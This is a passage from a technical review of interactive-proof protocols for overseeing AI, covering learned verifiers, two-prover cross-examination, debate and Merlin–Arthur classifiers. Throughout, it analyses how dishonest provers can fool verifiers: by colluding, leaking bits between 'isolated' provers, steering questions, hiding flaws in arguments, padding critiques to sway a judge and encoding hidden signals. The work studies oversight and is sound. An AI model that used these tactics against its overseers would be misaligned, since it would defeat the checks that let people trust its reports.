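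The verifier announces a random rule that any given item satisfies with probability 1/96, and asks for an item on the list that satisfies it. To answer, the prover sends one with the renumberings that show it belongs on the list. If the list has 24 items, the chance that any of them satisfies the rule is at most 24/96, or 25 percent. If it has 48, the chance is at least 37.5 percent, provided the rule treats any two items independently. Repeating the exchange and setting a threshold between the two rates makes the verdict as reliable as needed. The verifier's question contains no secret and doesn't refer to the prover's earlier messages.

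In theory, a moderate number of rounds adds little power either. László Babai showed that any fixed number of public-coin rounds can be reduced to two messages, a random challenge and an answer. Longer exchanges are thought to gain power only if the number of rounds grows with the size of the claim. For example, a protocol that allows eight questions regardless of the program's length would in theory do no better than one that allows a single well-designed random challenge.

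### Why a trained verifier may still want to follow up

These results assume a prover with unlimited computing power, and the conversion relies heavily on that power. In the secret-coin protocol for graphs of twenty points, the prover only has to recognise which of two graphs it has received. In the public-coin version, it has to search a list of at least about $2.4 \times 10^{18}$ items for one that satisfies an arbitrary rule. A trained network may manage the first task but fail at the second, and the verifier would then reject true claims.

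A trained verifier is also limited to a few questions. Suppose the prover defends a 200-line program by falsely claiming that line 12 handles empty lists. The verifier can then ask what line 12 returns when the list is empty. If it had instead picked lines to ask about at random in advance, each question would have had a 1 in 200 chance of being about line 12. A verifier limited to eight such questions would probably miss that line, whereas an ideal verifier could ask hundreds.

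However, follow-up questions give the prover some control over what the verifier asks. A prover that knows how the verifier reacts can steer the questions towards the parts of the program that are easy to defend by mentioning them. This doesn't work if the verifier chooses its questions at random. A weak verifier should probably mix random and follow-up questions, but the theory doesn't specify the proportion.

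Training can also unintentionally make the verifier's questions predictable. If one opening question works best on average, reinforcement learning tends to favour it until the verifier asks nothing else, and the prover then needs only one good answer. Suppose the verifier can ask about ten points in a false claim, and the prover has no good answer on three of them. If the verifier asks ten questions, each about a point chosen independently at random, it catches the false claim with probability $1 - 0.7^{10}$, or about 97 percent. It never catches the claim if it repeats the same question about a point the prover can answer well.

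The prover needs to take a position before it knows the question. *Interactive Proofs as a Unified Framework for Evaluating and Leveraging Verifiable Proof* (2026) enforces this in a set of tasks for language-model agents by making the prover commit to a message before the verifier draws the fresh random numbers used to check that message. This order guarantees that the prover cannot predict the questions, a guarantee that is missing when the verifier learns its own questions.

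### Testing for graph isomorphism

Hammond and Adam-Day tested whether a network could learn to ask useful questions. The claim to be verified is that two small graphs are isomorphic. Each graph has 7 to 11 points, joined at random with a probability between 0.2 and 0.8. The dataset contains 10,000 pairs of graphs, half of them isomorphic. Hammond and Adam-Day trained on 80 percent of the pairs and tested on the rest.

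They chose this task because the Weisfeiler–Leman test lets them set how much the verifier can see. The test starts by giving every point the same colour. In each round, every point gets a new colour determined by its old colour and the collection of its neighbours' colours. After one round, the colours show how many neighbours each point has; after two, they also show how many neighbours those neighbours have, and so on. If the two graphs ever differ in how many points have each colour, they cannot be isomorphic, but matching counts do not prove that they are.

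A graph neural network does much the same with numbers in place of colours. Each layer updates a point's numbers using those of its neighbours, so a two-layer network can't separate graphs that the test fails to separate in two rounds. Hammond and Adam-Day gave the verifier two layers and the prover five. On top of these, each network had a layer that compared the points of one graph with those of the other. This layer lets the verifier match up the colours, but doesn't carry information any further along the edges.

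The dataset contains many pairs that the verifier cannot classify on its own. The breakdown below assumes that the stated proportions are shares of the non-isomorphic pairs.

| Pairs | Number | Verdict if the verifier accepts whatever it can't separate |
|---|---|---|
| Not isomorphic, separable in one round | 500 | right |
| Not isomorphic, separable in two rounds | 1,000 | right |
| Not isomorphic, not separable in two rounds | 3,500 | wrong |
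| Isomorphic, made by shuffling a graph from a non-isomorphic pair | 2,500 | right |
| Isomorphic, made from a new graph | 2,500 | right |

Only 30 percent of the non-isomorphic pairs are separable in two rounds. An ideal lone verifier that applies the test therefore gets 6,500 pairs right, or 65 percent.

A network that learns from examples could do somewhat better than the test, because graphs that belong to hard pairs may have a typical look. If it recognised these graphs perfectly and rejected every pair that contained one, it would get the 3,500 hard pairs right but wrongly reject about 1,750 isomorphic pairs made from the same graphs, assuming the shuffled graphs were an even sample. Its accuracy would be about 82.5 percent. Perfect recognition is an extreme assumption, but a score slightly above 65 percent still wouldn't prove that the verifier had learned anything from the prover.

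### Asking for a counterpart

Hammond and Adam-Day describe a simple strategy. The verifier picks a random point in one graph, and the prover names a point in the other. If the two points are similar, the graphs are probably isomorphic.

But this can't be the whole explanation. When two rounds of colouring fail to separate a pair of graphs, every point in the first graph has a partner in the second with the same colour. A dishonest prover can always name that partner, so the verifier learns nothing new by comparing the two points' colours. The prover's answer helps only if the verifier uses it to examine the graphs again.

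Suppose the first graph is a ring of seven points plus a loose point, and the second is a triangle, a ring of four and a loose point. Every point except the loose ones has two neighbours, so these points all share the same colour however many rounds the test runs. The verifier asks for the counterpart of a point in the ring of seven, and the prover names a corner of the triangle. The verifier marks both points and runs the test again, treating the marks as an extra colour. After two rounds the counts differ, because the marked corner's neighbours are joined to each other and the marked ring point's neighbours are not. If the prover names a point in the ring of four, that point's neighbours share a second neighbour, which doesn't happen in the larger ring. If the prover names the loose point, the two marked points have different numbers of neighbours.

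If each answer reaches the verifier's network as a mark on the graphs, the network can use more of the graphs' structure with the same two layers. When the claim is true, an honest prover can always name a point that leaves the marked graphs alike. Each further question adds another mark, and a verifier that asked about every point would have a complete renumbering, which it could check line by line.

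Random choice matters here too. If the verifier asks about the loose point, the prover names the other loose point and reveals nothing. A random question avoids this seven times out of eight, but a verifier that always asked about the point with the fewest neighbours would never avoid it.

### Why the other protocols failed

Hammond and Adam-Day report that the verifier in the questioning protocol learned to classify valid instances almost perfectly, while performance did not improve under the one-message protocol, debate or two-prover cross-examination.

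The one-message verifier can't use the strategy because it can't send a question. The prover could volunteer a pair of points, but in the example it would choose the two loose ones. This failure also depends on the message format, which Hammond and Adam-Day list as pairs of nodes. A message that gave the entire renumbering would prove the claim outright, so in theory the one-message protocol can handle this task. Naming one of the roughly 40 million renumberings of 11 points takes about 25 bits, while naming one of the 121 possible pairs takes about 7. The experiment therefore shows that one short message is not enough, but it doesn't test a long one.

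In debate and cross-examination (mnip), the verifier can ask one prover the same question and ignore the other. Hammond and Adam-Day say only that this strategy is harder to learn with several provers. A likely reason is that the verifier has to learn whose answers to use while all the agents are changing. In debate, one prover also gains from giving answers that make isomorphic graphs look different. Neither explanation has been tested separately.

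The training method makes such difficulties worse. Hammond and Adam-Day used independent proximal policy optimisation (PPO), in which each agent treats the others as part of its surroundings. PPO is a reinforcement-learning method that makes actions more likely if they earned more reward than expected, and limits the size of each change. They trained for 5,000 steps, with 10 random seeds for each protocol. Early in training, the agents can get stuck with a verifier that ignores the prover, and each additional agent makes this harder to escape. Rewards also shrank by 5 percent per step. If each message counts as a step, a correct verdict ten messages later is worth only about 60 percent as much, which discourages long exchanges.

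Another result suggests that something in the training went wrong. Hammond and Adam-Day varied the number of layers in the verifier under the three unsuccessful protocols, and performance hardly changed. A deeper verifier can run more rounds of the Weisfeiler–Leman test, so it needs less help. If its accuracy does not improve, it isn't even using what it could compute alone, a failure that the missing questioning strategy can't explain.

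### Verifier size, random answers and the amount of data

Hammond and Adam-Day varied the width and depth of the verifier's network in the questioning protocol. As a baseline, they ran the same protocol with a prover that answers at random. The verifier has the same network and can still ask questions, but it learns nothing from the replies, so any difference between the two conditions must come from the content of the prover's messages.

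Only the larger verifiers solved the task. The trained prover helped most when the verifier could not solve the task alone but could do so after learning to use the prover's answers. The prover adds little for a verifier that can already separate most pairs, and a verifier that is too small may be unable to make sense of the answers. The range between these extremes is the one that matters for overseeing AI systems, where the hope is that a verifier can check what it could not have found itself.

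Accuracy jumped at about 10,000 training pairs rather than rising steadily with the amount of data. The agents seem to either find a strategy or miss it altogether. The jump also affects the comparison between protocols, because the questioning protocol starts to work at that point. If the other protocols need more data to start working, a dataset of this size would make them look worse than they are.

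### What one easy strategy can show

The experiment is good evidence that two networks can learn a questioning strategy from rewards alone, since nobody programmed the verifier to pick a point or the prover to match it. The comparison with the random prover also shows that the prover's answers help the verifier.

It isn't clear how far the verifier can rely on the prover's messages. Anil and colleagues warn that high accuracy during training may come from a "tell", a feature of the prover's messages that happens to correlate with the right answer. A prover might name points with many neighbours more often when the graphs differ. The verifier could then do well without checking anything, until it faced a better prover that didn't do this. Testing on held-out graphs doesn't rule this out, because the verifier still faces the prover it trained with. An attack on the frozen verifier, like those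 Anil and colleagues ran, could expose a tell, but Hammond and Adam-Day report no such attack for the graph task. The near-perfect verdicts are therefore better evidence of how the verifier performs with this particular prover than of soundness.

The task also can't be used to rank the protocols, because it has one natural strategy, which suits short exchanges between a verifier and a single prover. Hammond and Adam-Day attribute the result mainly to this, and treat the task chiefly as a way to study verifier size. A task in which the prover could send a full certificate would favour the one-message protocol, and one in which a liar had to keep two separate stories consistent would favour cross-examination.

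Even for the questioning protocol, the result provides little evidence about whether follow-up questions help. The strategy needs only one random question and one answer, and if the verifier asks more questions, it can choose them without using the prover's earlier answers. One could test whether reacting to answers helps by drawing the questions at random, training one verifier only to judge the replies, and comparing it with a verifier that also learns what to ask. If the two did equally well on graphs, that would match what Goldwasser and Sipser's theorem predicts for an ideal verifier. Programs would be a harder test, because a random question about a program is rarely about the bug.

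## Two isolated provers and cross-examination

A single prover sees all of the verifier's questions, so it can keep its answers consistent even when they are false. For example, if it claims that a buggy program returns 0 for an empty list, it can fit its later answers to that claim. Consistency is therefore only weak evidence that the answers are true.

The verifier can ask a second prover, which can't hear the exchange with the first, about a detail the first has just described, without revealing why. The answers are sure to match only if the provers agreed on that detail beforehand, and agreed on the same version for every question that might involve it. In effect, both provers have to answer from one fixed document, which the verifier can spot-check even if it is far too long to read.

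### A false claim about 20 clauses

A small logical formula with 20 clauses shows how the check works. Each clause sets a condition on each of three variables, such as "x is true, or y is false, or z is true", and at least one of the conditions must hold. The provers claim that some assignment of true and false to the variables satisfies all 20 clauses, but none does.

1. The verifier picks one of the 20 clauses at random, and then one of its three variables at random.
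2. It sends the whole clause to one prover (the clause prover), which replies with values for all three variables.
3. It sends only the variable to the other prover (the variable prover), which replies with a value.
4. It rejects the claim if the three values break the clause, or if the provers disagree about the variable they were both asked about.

The variable prover sees only the name of a variable, so its possible replies define one complete assignment. That assignment violates at least one clause, because the formula has no solution. The verifier picks a violated clause with probability at least 1/20. The clause prover then has to return values that satisfy the clause, so it must contradict the variable prover's assignment on at least one of the three variables. The verifier checks that variable with probability at least 1/3, so it catches the contradiction with probability at least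 1/60 per round.

The probability that the lie goes undetected over 275 rounds is at most $(59/60)^{275}$, just under 1 percent. The provers may remember their own earlier questions, but this doesn't help, because neither learns what the verifier is asking the other in the current round. If the formula does have a solution, honest provers both answer from it and pass every round.

A single prover that sees both questions can easily cheat. Asked for the clause above and for x, it picks any three values that satisfy the clause and repeats the value it gave x. If a later clause requires x to be false, it changes the value. The verifier could catch this by comparing answers across rounds, but only because 20 clauses contain at most 60 variables. For a formula that small, the prover could simply send the whole assignment. Two provers are useful when the assignment is astronomically long, because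 the verifier then almost never asks about the same variable twice, and a single prover can make up new values each round.

Lies can be harder to catch in longer formulas. If a formula has a million clauses, an assignment might break only one, and the chance of catching the lie falls to one in three million per round. The PCP theorem, which is about proofs that a verifier can check by reading a few places, solves this by showing that the formula can be rewritten so that every assignment breaks at least a fixed share of the conditions. *Multi-Prover Interactive Proof Systems with Leakage* (Asadi, Hasegawa and Le Gall, 2026) gives the general rule for conditions on two variables. If no assignment satisfies more than a share $s$ of them, the provers pass the consistency check with probability at most $(1+s)/2$. With $s = 0.5$, 17 rounds are enough to catch the lie with 99 percent probability,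 however long the formula is.

These counts assume that the rounds run one after another. *The Aldous–Lyons Conjecture II* (2025) explains that if the verifier sends all its questions at once, each prover can adapt every answer to the whole batch. The errors then do not simply multiply. Ran Raz proved in the 1990s that the error still shrinks exponentially with the number of questions, though more slowly.

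A second prover helps most when the exchange is short. With a single prover, a verifier can check no more problems in any fixed number of rounds than it can with one random challenge and one answer, whereas one round with one question to each of two isolated provers is enough to check every problem in NEXP. This is encouraging for trained verifiers, which usually get only a few questions, but it assumes that the verifier asks exactly the right ones.

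### The learned version

Hammond and Adam-Day's two-prover cross-examination protocol (mnip) adds a second prover to their single-prover questioning protocol. The verifier talks to each prover in a separate channel, so neither prover sees the other's exchange with the verifier. Nobody supplies the questions, so the verifier has to learn on its own that asking the provers overlapping questions is useful.

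Both provers have the same loss as the prover in the questioning protocol, and the verifier's loss is unchanged. Soundness now has to hold against every pair of provers.

In mnip, the provers share a loss, so neither gains by exposing the other, and the verifier has to find the contradictions itself. *Debate is efficient with your time* (2026) uses the term "cross-examination" for a different arrangement, in which one prover carries out a computation and the other either accepts it or points to an error. This requires the second prover to have a reason to look for errors.

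The provers may agree beforehand on a joint strategy and a shared source of random numbers. For example, a shared coin toss could decide which of two assignments both provers will use. Sharing randomness doesn't help them with the 20 clauses, because either assignment breaks at least one, but it does affect which equilibria matter. Agents randomise independently in a Nash equilibrium, whereas in a correlated equilibrium they act on a common signal and no agent gains by departing from its part of the plan alone. Hammond and Adam-Day use a correlated equilibrium in which only the provers share the signal.

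Soundness requires ruling out gains from the provers changing their answers together, as well as gains by one prover alone. Suppose the verifier asks both provers whether a buggy program handles empty lists, and accepts the program only if both answer yes. If both honestly answer no, neither can get the program accepted by switching to yes alone, because the answers would then differ. But if both switch, the verifier accepts the buggy program every time.

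The proof of Theorem 11 deals with this by treating the two provers as a single player that chooses both strategies to minimise the shared loss. The theorem is the two-prover counterpart of Theorem 8, with approximate correlated equilibria in place of ordinary ones and equally loose tolerances. It assumes the provers are isolated and does not compare two provers with one.

In cases like the empty-list example, a training method that updates each prover separately can leave the pair stuck at honest answers, because both would have to change at the same time. The verifier would then look sound in tests, even though two provers trained together could fool it. An attack on a trained mnip verifier should therefore optimise both provers jointly.

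### Two copies of one model

The provers can be two copies of one model, because they are allowed to plan together in advance. Two copies have in effect agreed on everything already, and the soundness condition covers such pairs. In Hammond and Adam-Day's code experiment, for example, both provers were GPT-4o.

Lance Fortnow and colleagues proved that a verifier questioning one memoryless prover, which answers each question without regard to earlier ones, can check the same problems as a verifier with several isolated provers. *A Multi-Prover Interactive Protocol for Certification of Resolution Refutations* (Czerner, Krauss and colleagues, 2026) draws on this theorem. A verifier could come close to having a memoryless prover by asking a language model each question in a fresh session, provided that the system carries nothing over between sessions.

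Copies of the same prover create a problem for a verifier that learns to reward agreement. In the 20-clause protocol, the verifier checks both that the provers agree and that the three values satisfy the clause. If it stopped checking the clause, two provers that answered "true" to everything would always agree and so always pass. Requiring agreement keeps the provers' answers consistent, but the verifier still needs a way to find where those answers are wrong.

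Two copies of a model will often make the same mistake. Suppose a model misreads a certain line of code in 90 percent of sessions, and there are only two ways to read it. Two independent sessions agree on the wrong reading 81 percent of the time and on the right one 1 percent of the time, so when they agree, they are wrong about 99 percent of the time. A verifier that took agreement as evidence of truth would assign high confidence to wrong answers on the questions the model usually gets wrong.

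For programs, the verifier can sometimes add a check of its own. It could ask one prover for the values of all variables before and after a randomly chosen step of a run, and ask the other for just one of those values. It would then compare the answers and work out whether that line of code turns the first set of values into the second. This could expose a false account of what the program does, but it would not settle whether the program does what the customer asked for.

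### When the provers can talk

One bit of communication per round is enough to defeat the 20-clause protocol. The provers agree beforehand on an assignment and its opposite, with every true and false swapped. If a clause fails under the first assignment, all three of its conditions fail, so all three hold under the opposite. Every clause therefore holds under at least one of the two. In each round, the clause prover picks an assignment that satisfies its clause and uses the bit to tell the variable prover which one it picked, so the provers always pass.

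Asadi, Hasegawa and Le Gall studied how to make two-prover protocols withstand a bounded amount of such communication, which they call leakage. Their main argument is that isolated provers can imitate leaky ones. Suppose two provers that exchange $\ell$ bits fool the verifier with probability $p$. Two isolated provers could use their shared random numbers to guess those $\ell$ bits and continue as if they had exchanged them. The guess is right with probability $2^{-\ell}$, so the isolated provers succeed with probability at least $2^{-\ell}p$. Leaking $\ell$ bits therefore raises the provers' chance of success by at most a factor of $2^\ell$.

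The remedy is to start from a much smaller soundness error. If the clause and variable provers can exchange 10 bits over the whole run, their chance of success rises by a factor of at most 1,024. About 410 extra rounds offset this, at 41 rounds per bit. This assumes that the provers fix in advance when they will send the bits, because the timing of a message can itself carry information. The remedy fails if the provers leak one bit per round, because the bit leaked in each extra round can raise their chance of success by more than the round lowers it.

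Asadi and colleagues repeat the questions in parallel instead, which makes the messages longer. In the table, $n$ is the size of the claim, and "one-way" means that one prover answers first and may then send bits to the other prover before that prover receives its question.

| Problems covered | Bits that may leak | Question length | Answer length |
|---|---|---|---|
| NEXP | $\ell$, up to any fixed power of $n$ | $\ell$ times a power of $n$ | proportional to $\ell$ |
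| NP | $\ell$, up to any fixed power of $n$ | proportional to $\ell \log n$ | proportional to $\ell$ |
| NP | a constant number, one-way | $2\log n$ plus a term of order $\log\log n$ | constant |
| NP | a constant times $\log n$, one-way | proportional to $\log n$ | $\log n$ times a power of $\log\log n$ |

The protocol in the last row has the further drawback that the bound on its soundness error approaches 1 as the claims get longer, so the protocol would need more repetition to be useful.

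In all these protocols, each question must contain more bits than the provers can leak to each other. Otherwise one prover can forward its question to the other, and the verifier is in effect questioning a single prover. Hammond and Adam-Day's language models send messages of up to 150 words, so one prover could forward a whole question in a single message. The leakage results therefore apply when provers leak a few bits, but not when they have an open channel between them.

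Isolation can also fail because of what the verifier writes. As an example of cross-examination, Hammond and Adam-Day suggest that the verifier could send parts of the code, or one prover's answers, to the other prover. Sending code is harmless because both provers already have it, but sending one prover's answers shows the other what to match. If the verifier asks, "The other expert says that line 12 handles empty lists. Is that right?", the prover can just say yes. It has to commit to an answer of its own if the verifier instead asks, "What does the program return for an empty list?"

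Follow-up questions can leak information more subtly. If the verifier asks the second prover about line 12 because the first prover has just mentioned it, the question reveals something about the first prover's answer. A verifier can avoid this by writing both questions before it reads either reply, as in the one-round protocols of the theory, but it is then less able to follow up on a suspicious answer.

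The verifier can't tell from the replies whether isolation has held. Czerner and colleagues point out that a verifier can't check that two provers are independent or that one prover is memoryless. They conclude that such protocols can provide safety but are unsuitable where security is needed. This seriously limits their use in AI oversight if the concern is a model that deceives on purpose. In August 2026, the AI evaluation organisation METR reported in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages. Whoever runs the protocol has to enforce isolation by other means, such as separate machines and no shared files.

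### A hand-built protocol for resolution refutations

Czerner and colleagues' protocol, ResCertify, shows what two provers can do when people design the questions. The provers have to show that a formula has no solution, which is the reverse of the claim in the 20-clause example. SAT solvers, which are programs that search for solutions, can support this claim with a resolution refutation. Resolution combines two clauses into a new one that follows from them. For example, it derives "y or z" from "x or y" and "not x or z". A refutation is a list of such steps that ends in a contradiction, and it can be exponentially longer than the formula.

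ResCertify lets the verifier check the refutation without reading it. The provers encode the refutation as three polynomials. One represents the list of clauses, and the other two record which earlier clauses each new clause came from. The rules for a correct refutation then become an arithmetic expression that must equal zero for every choice of true and false.

The verifier evaluates this expression at a random point, with variables taking values from a large range of numbers instead of just 0 and 1. It asks one prover for the values of the expression's parts and checks that the sums and products are correct. These checks eventually lead back to the three polynomials, and the verifier asks the other prover for the value of each at a single point. That prover sees only the point, just as the variable prover in the 20-clause example sees only a variable.

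Polynomials make it possible to detect one broken clause in a million. A low-degree polynomial that is not zero everywhere is zero at only a small share of points, so a single wrong step in the refutation shows up at almost every point. Czerner and colleagues used arithmetic with about $2.3 \times 10^{18}$ different numbers. Up to a constant factor, the error bound for this check is the formula's size times its number of variables, divided by the count of numbers. Even if the product were a billion, the bound would be less than one in two billion.

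They tested the protocol on 2,890 unsatisfiable formulas with up to 250 variables and 1,688 clauses. All but 16 runs finished within an hour. On the larger formulas, the verifier was about 1,000 times faster than tracecheck, a conventional program that reads the whole refutation. The messages to the verifier were about 1,000 times smaller than the refutation. Both advantages grew with the size of the formula.

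To achieve this, the provers needed about 150 times as long as picosat, the SAT solver in the tests, took to produce the refutation. Czerner and colleagues say the provers' speed was the limiting factor on the size of the formulas, which were small by SAT competition standards. They also note that picosat and tracecheck are not state of the art, so the speed-up over a modern checker could be different.

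The implementation left out the protocol's test that the second prover's values come from polynomials of the required form, and the verifier assumed that they do. Czerner and colleagues argue that this is reasonable if the solver's code is public, because checking that a program produces an object of the right type is easier than checking that the object is correct. But with this assumption, a single prover is enough. The experiment therefore measures the resources the main check needs and doesn't test whether the full protocol withstands two dishonest provers.

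### Fixed questions and learned questions

ResCertify's questions come from a fixed random procedure, and its error bound holds for any isolated provers, including ones that have studied the protocol. Both properties depend on the exact definition of a correct refutation. A learned verifier doesn't need such a definition, but it has to discover which questions overlap in a revealing way, and it has no error bound.

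Training may also remove useful questions once it has found them. Suppose overlapping questions expose contradictions early on, and the provers learn to keep their stories consistent. The verifier then finds no more contradictions with these questions and gains more reward by asking about something else. If it drops them, the provers no longer need to be consistent, but accuracy during training would not fall until a pair of provers exploited the change.

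Experiments with neural networks do not yet show a clear advantage for a second prover. In Hammond and Adam-Day's graph task, mnip did not improve accuracy. In their code task, a GPT-4o-mini verifier gained about as much accuracy from questioning two GPT-4o provers as from questioning one. Neither result suggests that the theoretical gain from a second prover, from PSPACE to NEXP, carries over to average accuracy.

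*Trust but Verify* implements part of the setup needed for cross-examination, using prompted language models. Its prover and verifier keep separate conversation histories, and the verifier sees the prover's answer, sub-claims and a paragraph of reasoning, but not its internal chain of thought. Because it has only one prover, the verifier has no independent account to compare with the prover's. One way to get a second account would be to turn each sub-claim into a neutral question and ask the same model in a fresh session.

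A mixed design could fix the questioning, which is the easiest part of the theory to specify, and train the verifier only to judge the answers. A fixed script would choose a random piece of the code, ask one prover about the whole piece and the other about a single detail of it, and send both questions before reading either reply. This would prevent the verifier from quoting one prover to the other or dropping the overlapping questions, but random pieces of a long program would often miss the bug.

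To test whether a trained mnip verifier benefits from the provers' isolation, an experimenter could let the two provers read each other's conversations, train them further as a team against the frozen verifier, and compare them with a team that had the same extra training but stayed isolated. If the verifier made no more errors against the communicating provers than against the isolated ones, it was not using its questions to exploit the isolation, and any benefit from the second prover would have to come from something else, such as a second explanation of the code.

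## Two opposed provers: debate and Merlin–Arthur classifiers

In cross-examination, the verifier has to find the contradictions itself. In debate, two provers argue for opposite answers, and each wins by persuading the verifier that the other is wrong, so each has a reason to point out the other's contradictions. The Merlin–Arthur classifier also has two opposed provers, one helpful and one hostile, but the verifier receives a message from only one of them and doesn't know which.

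### How a debate runs

Hammond and Adam-Day describe debate as a game in which all three agents share one channel.

1. Each prover declares an answer.
2. The provers and the verifier take turns in a fixed order, and everyone sees every message.
3. On its turn, the verifier either lets the debate continue or names a winner, whose answer becomes the verdict.

Let $w$ be the prover that the verifier names, $a_w$ that prover's answer and $y$ the correct one. The losses are

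$$\mathcal{L}^{1} = -P(w=1), \qquad \mathcal{L}^{2} = -P(w=2), \qquad \mathcal{L}^{v} = -P(a_w = y).$$

If the verifier chooses prover 1 with probability 0.7, the provers' losses are −0.7 and −0.3. One prover's gain is the other's loss, whether the claim is true or false. The correct answer appears only in the verifier's loss, so debate rewards honesty only if the truth is easier to defend than a falsehood.

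In the ideal case it is. Suppose a prover claims that a computation of about a million steps ends in "yes", and the verifier has time to check only one step.

1. The prover writes down the state of the computer's memory halfway through.
2. The opponent picks the half that it says contains a mistake.
3. They repeat this with the chosen half. After 20 rounds a single step is left, and the verifier checks it.

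If the claim is false, at least one half must contain a mistake whatever the prover writes down, so the opponent can always pick a faulty half. If the claim is true, an honest prover writes down the real states, and neither half contains a mistake. The verifier therefore reaches the right verdict without using randomness. A computation that uses polynomial memory may take exponentially many steps, but repeated halving reduces it to a single step in polynomially many rounds. This is why debate can decide every problem in PSPACE, as Irving, Christiano and Amodei showed in 2018.

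The argument depends on the opponent knowing which half is wrong. An opponent that can rerun no more than 1,000 steps has to guess in each of the first ten rounds, so it catches a prover that hides its mistake well in only about one in a thousand debates. *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) lists this among debate's known limitations as "obfuscated arguments", in which a dishonest debater produces an argument whose flaw is very hard to find.

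### The Merlin–Arthur classifier

In *Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen, Sharma and colleagues, 2022), the verifier, Arthur, sees a single feature of the input, such as a patch of an image, which is far less than a debate would show him. A helpful prover, Merlin, picks features that lead Arthur to the right class, and a hostile one, Morgana, picks features that lead him to the wrong class. Both must choose features that are really in the input. In Hammond and Adam-Day's version of the game, a coin toss decides which of them sends the feature. Arthur may answer "not sure".

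Let $v(y \mid m)$ be the probability that Arthur names the correct class after seeing feature $m$, and $v(0 \mid m)$ the probability of "not sure". With $m$ for Merlin's feature and $\hat m$ for Morgana's, the losses are

$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{Merlin}} = \mathbb{E}\left[-\ln v(y \mid m)\right], \qquad \mathcal{L}^{\text{Morgana}} = \mathbb{E}\left[\ln\left(v(y \mid \hat m) + v(0 \mid \hat m)\right)\right],$$

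$$\mathcal{L}^{\text{Arthur}} = (1-\gamma)\,\mathcal{L}^{\text{Merlin}} - \gamma\,\mathcal{L}^{\text{Morgana}}.$$

Arthur can answer "not sure" without penalty when Morgana sent the feature, but that answer counts as a failure when Merlin sent it. The weight $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, sets how much Arthur's training emphasizes resisting Morgana relative to understanding Merlin. Wäldchen and colleagues keep it above 0.5 when they want good soundness.

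For example, the input might be a photograph of a boat, with "island" as the only other class and $\gamma = 2/3$. Merlin might send a patch with a sail, and Arthur answers "boat" with probability 0.8, so Merlin's loss is $-\ln 0.8$, or about 0.22. Morgana might send a patch of sky, and Arthur answers "boat" with probability 0.1, "island" with 0.3 and "not sure" with 0.6, so Morgana's loss is $\ln(0.1 + 0.6)$, or about −0.36. Arthur's loss on this photograph is $\frac{1}{3} \times 0.22 + \frac{2}{3} \times 0.36$, or about 0.31.

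Morgana's purpose is to break private codes. If sea and sky are equally common in both classes, Merlin and Arthur could agree on sky for islands and sea for boats, and classify every photograph correctly using patches that carry no information about the class. Morgana can then send the sky from a boat photograph. Suppose Arthur receives the same patch of sky equally often from Merlin, for island photographs, and from Morgana, for boat photographs. If $q$ is the probability that Arthur answers "island", the loss is proportional to $-(1-\gamma)\ln q - \gamma \ln(1-q)$, which is lowest at $q = 1-\gamma$, here 1/3. Merlin's loss from sending sky for an island photograph is then about 1.1. Sending a palm tree, which no boat photograph contains, can bring that close to 0, so Merlin has a reason to switch.

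Wäldchen and colleagues turn this into a guarantee about Merlin's features. Their measure is precision: the average probability that another input containing the feature belongs to the same class as the input Merlin took it from. They prove that

$$\text{precision} \ge 1 - \epsilon_c - \frac{\kappa\,\epsilon_s/\alpha}{1 - \epsilon_c + \kappa\,\epsilon_s/(\alpha B)}.$$

Here $\epsilon_c$ is the share of inputs on which Merlin fails to get the right answer from Arthur, and $\epsilon_s$ is the share on which Morgana gets a wrong one, each for the class where it is higher. Both are averages over inputs against one particular Morgana, so they can be measured on a test set, unlike the worst-case errors in the definition of a valid proof system. $B$ is the ratio of the class sizes, and $\alpha$ compares Morgana's success at finding convincing features with Merlin's. $\kappa$ is large when features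 that are spread over many inputs in one class are concentrated in a few inputs in the other.

An example from the paper with $\kappa = 6$ shows why $\kappa$ matters. One class has six pictures of a single fish and one picture of six pieces of fruit; the other has six pictures of a single piece of fruit and one picture of six fish. Each individual fish appears once in each class, so recognizing it doesn't help identify the class. Yet if Arthur takes any fish to mean the first class and any fruit to mean the second, he misclassifies only the two group pictures out of fourteen.

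With both errors at 5 percent and the other quantities at 1, the bound is 0.90. Raising $\kappa$ to 6 lowers it to 0.71. If Morgana instead has a tenth of Merlin's success, the bound falls to 0.61. Nobody can yet measure $\kappa$ for a realistic dataset. Its general upper limit is the number of features an input can contain, which is enormous if any set of pixels counts as a feature. Wäldchen and colleagues assume that $\kappa$ is small and $\alpha$ is not, and conjecture that Merlin would find it computationally hard to exploit a large $\kappa$.

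The experiments are small. In one, they trained the classifier on a version of the UCI Census Income dataset to accept only men, while penalising Merlin for revealing a person's sex. With $\gamma = 0$, Merlin hid the person's sex but signalled it through other features, sending "education" for men and "working hours" for women. With $\gamma = 0.67$, Merlin went back to sending "sex". A heavier penalty made Merlin hide it again, but accuracy fell to 45 percent, so the classifier could no longer discriminate by sex. On pairs of MNIST handwritten digits, the measured precision stayed above the bound in ten training runs. The bound was tight for large patches but dropped sharply for small ones. *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) applies the same framework to features that stand for concepts rather than pixels.

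The guarantee depends on Arthur seeing only the feature. In Hammond and Adam-Day's general game, every agent sees the whole input, so the verifier may base its verdict on something neither prover sent.

### One flaw against every line

In a debate about whether a program is correct, the prover defending the program usually has the harder job. Its opponent can prove the program faulty with one failing input. Because no single input proves the program correct, the defender must be ready to answer an objection to any line, and the verifier has to follow every answer.

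This imbalance makes no difference with an ideal verifier, which never misjudges the step that the dispute comes down to. But if a fallible verifier dismisses each unfounded charge 95 percent of the time, and the accuser makes ten independent charges, the verifier dismisses all ten only about 60 percent of the time. The imbalance therefore helps the verifier reach the right verdict when the program is faulty, but hinders it when the program is correct. Debate with a weak verifier is likely to reject too much good code.

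Training can make this worse. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a Gemini 2.5 Flash-class model both to solve competition-style mathematics problems and to criticise the solutions, with a weaker, frozen model as the judge. In early runs the critiques grew much longer and the critic won on almost every problem, because the judge tended to favour long texts. Limits of up to 150 words on each critique restored the balance but left the critic less room to explain a real error.

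Another remedy is to let the opponent agree. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, used a critic that could endorse or dispute a proposed answer. Where the critic helped, the judge accepted wrong answers 7 to 10 percentage points less often and rejected right ones about as often as before. A critic that doesn't have to object has less reason to invent faults, but Elasky and colleagues didn't train theirs to win, and a critic trained to win might behave differently.

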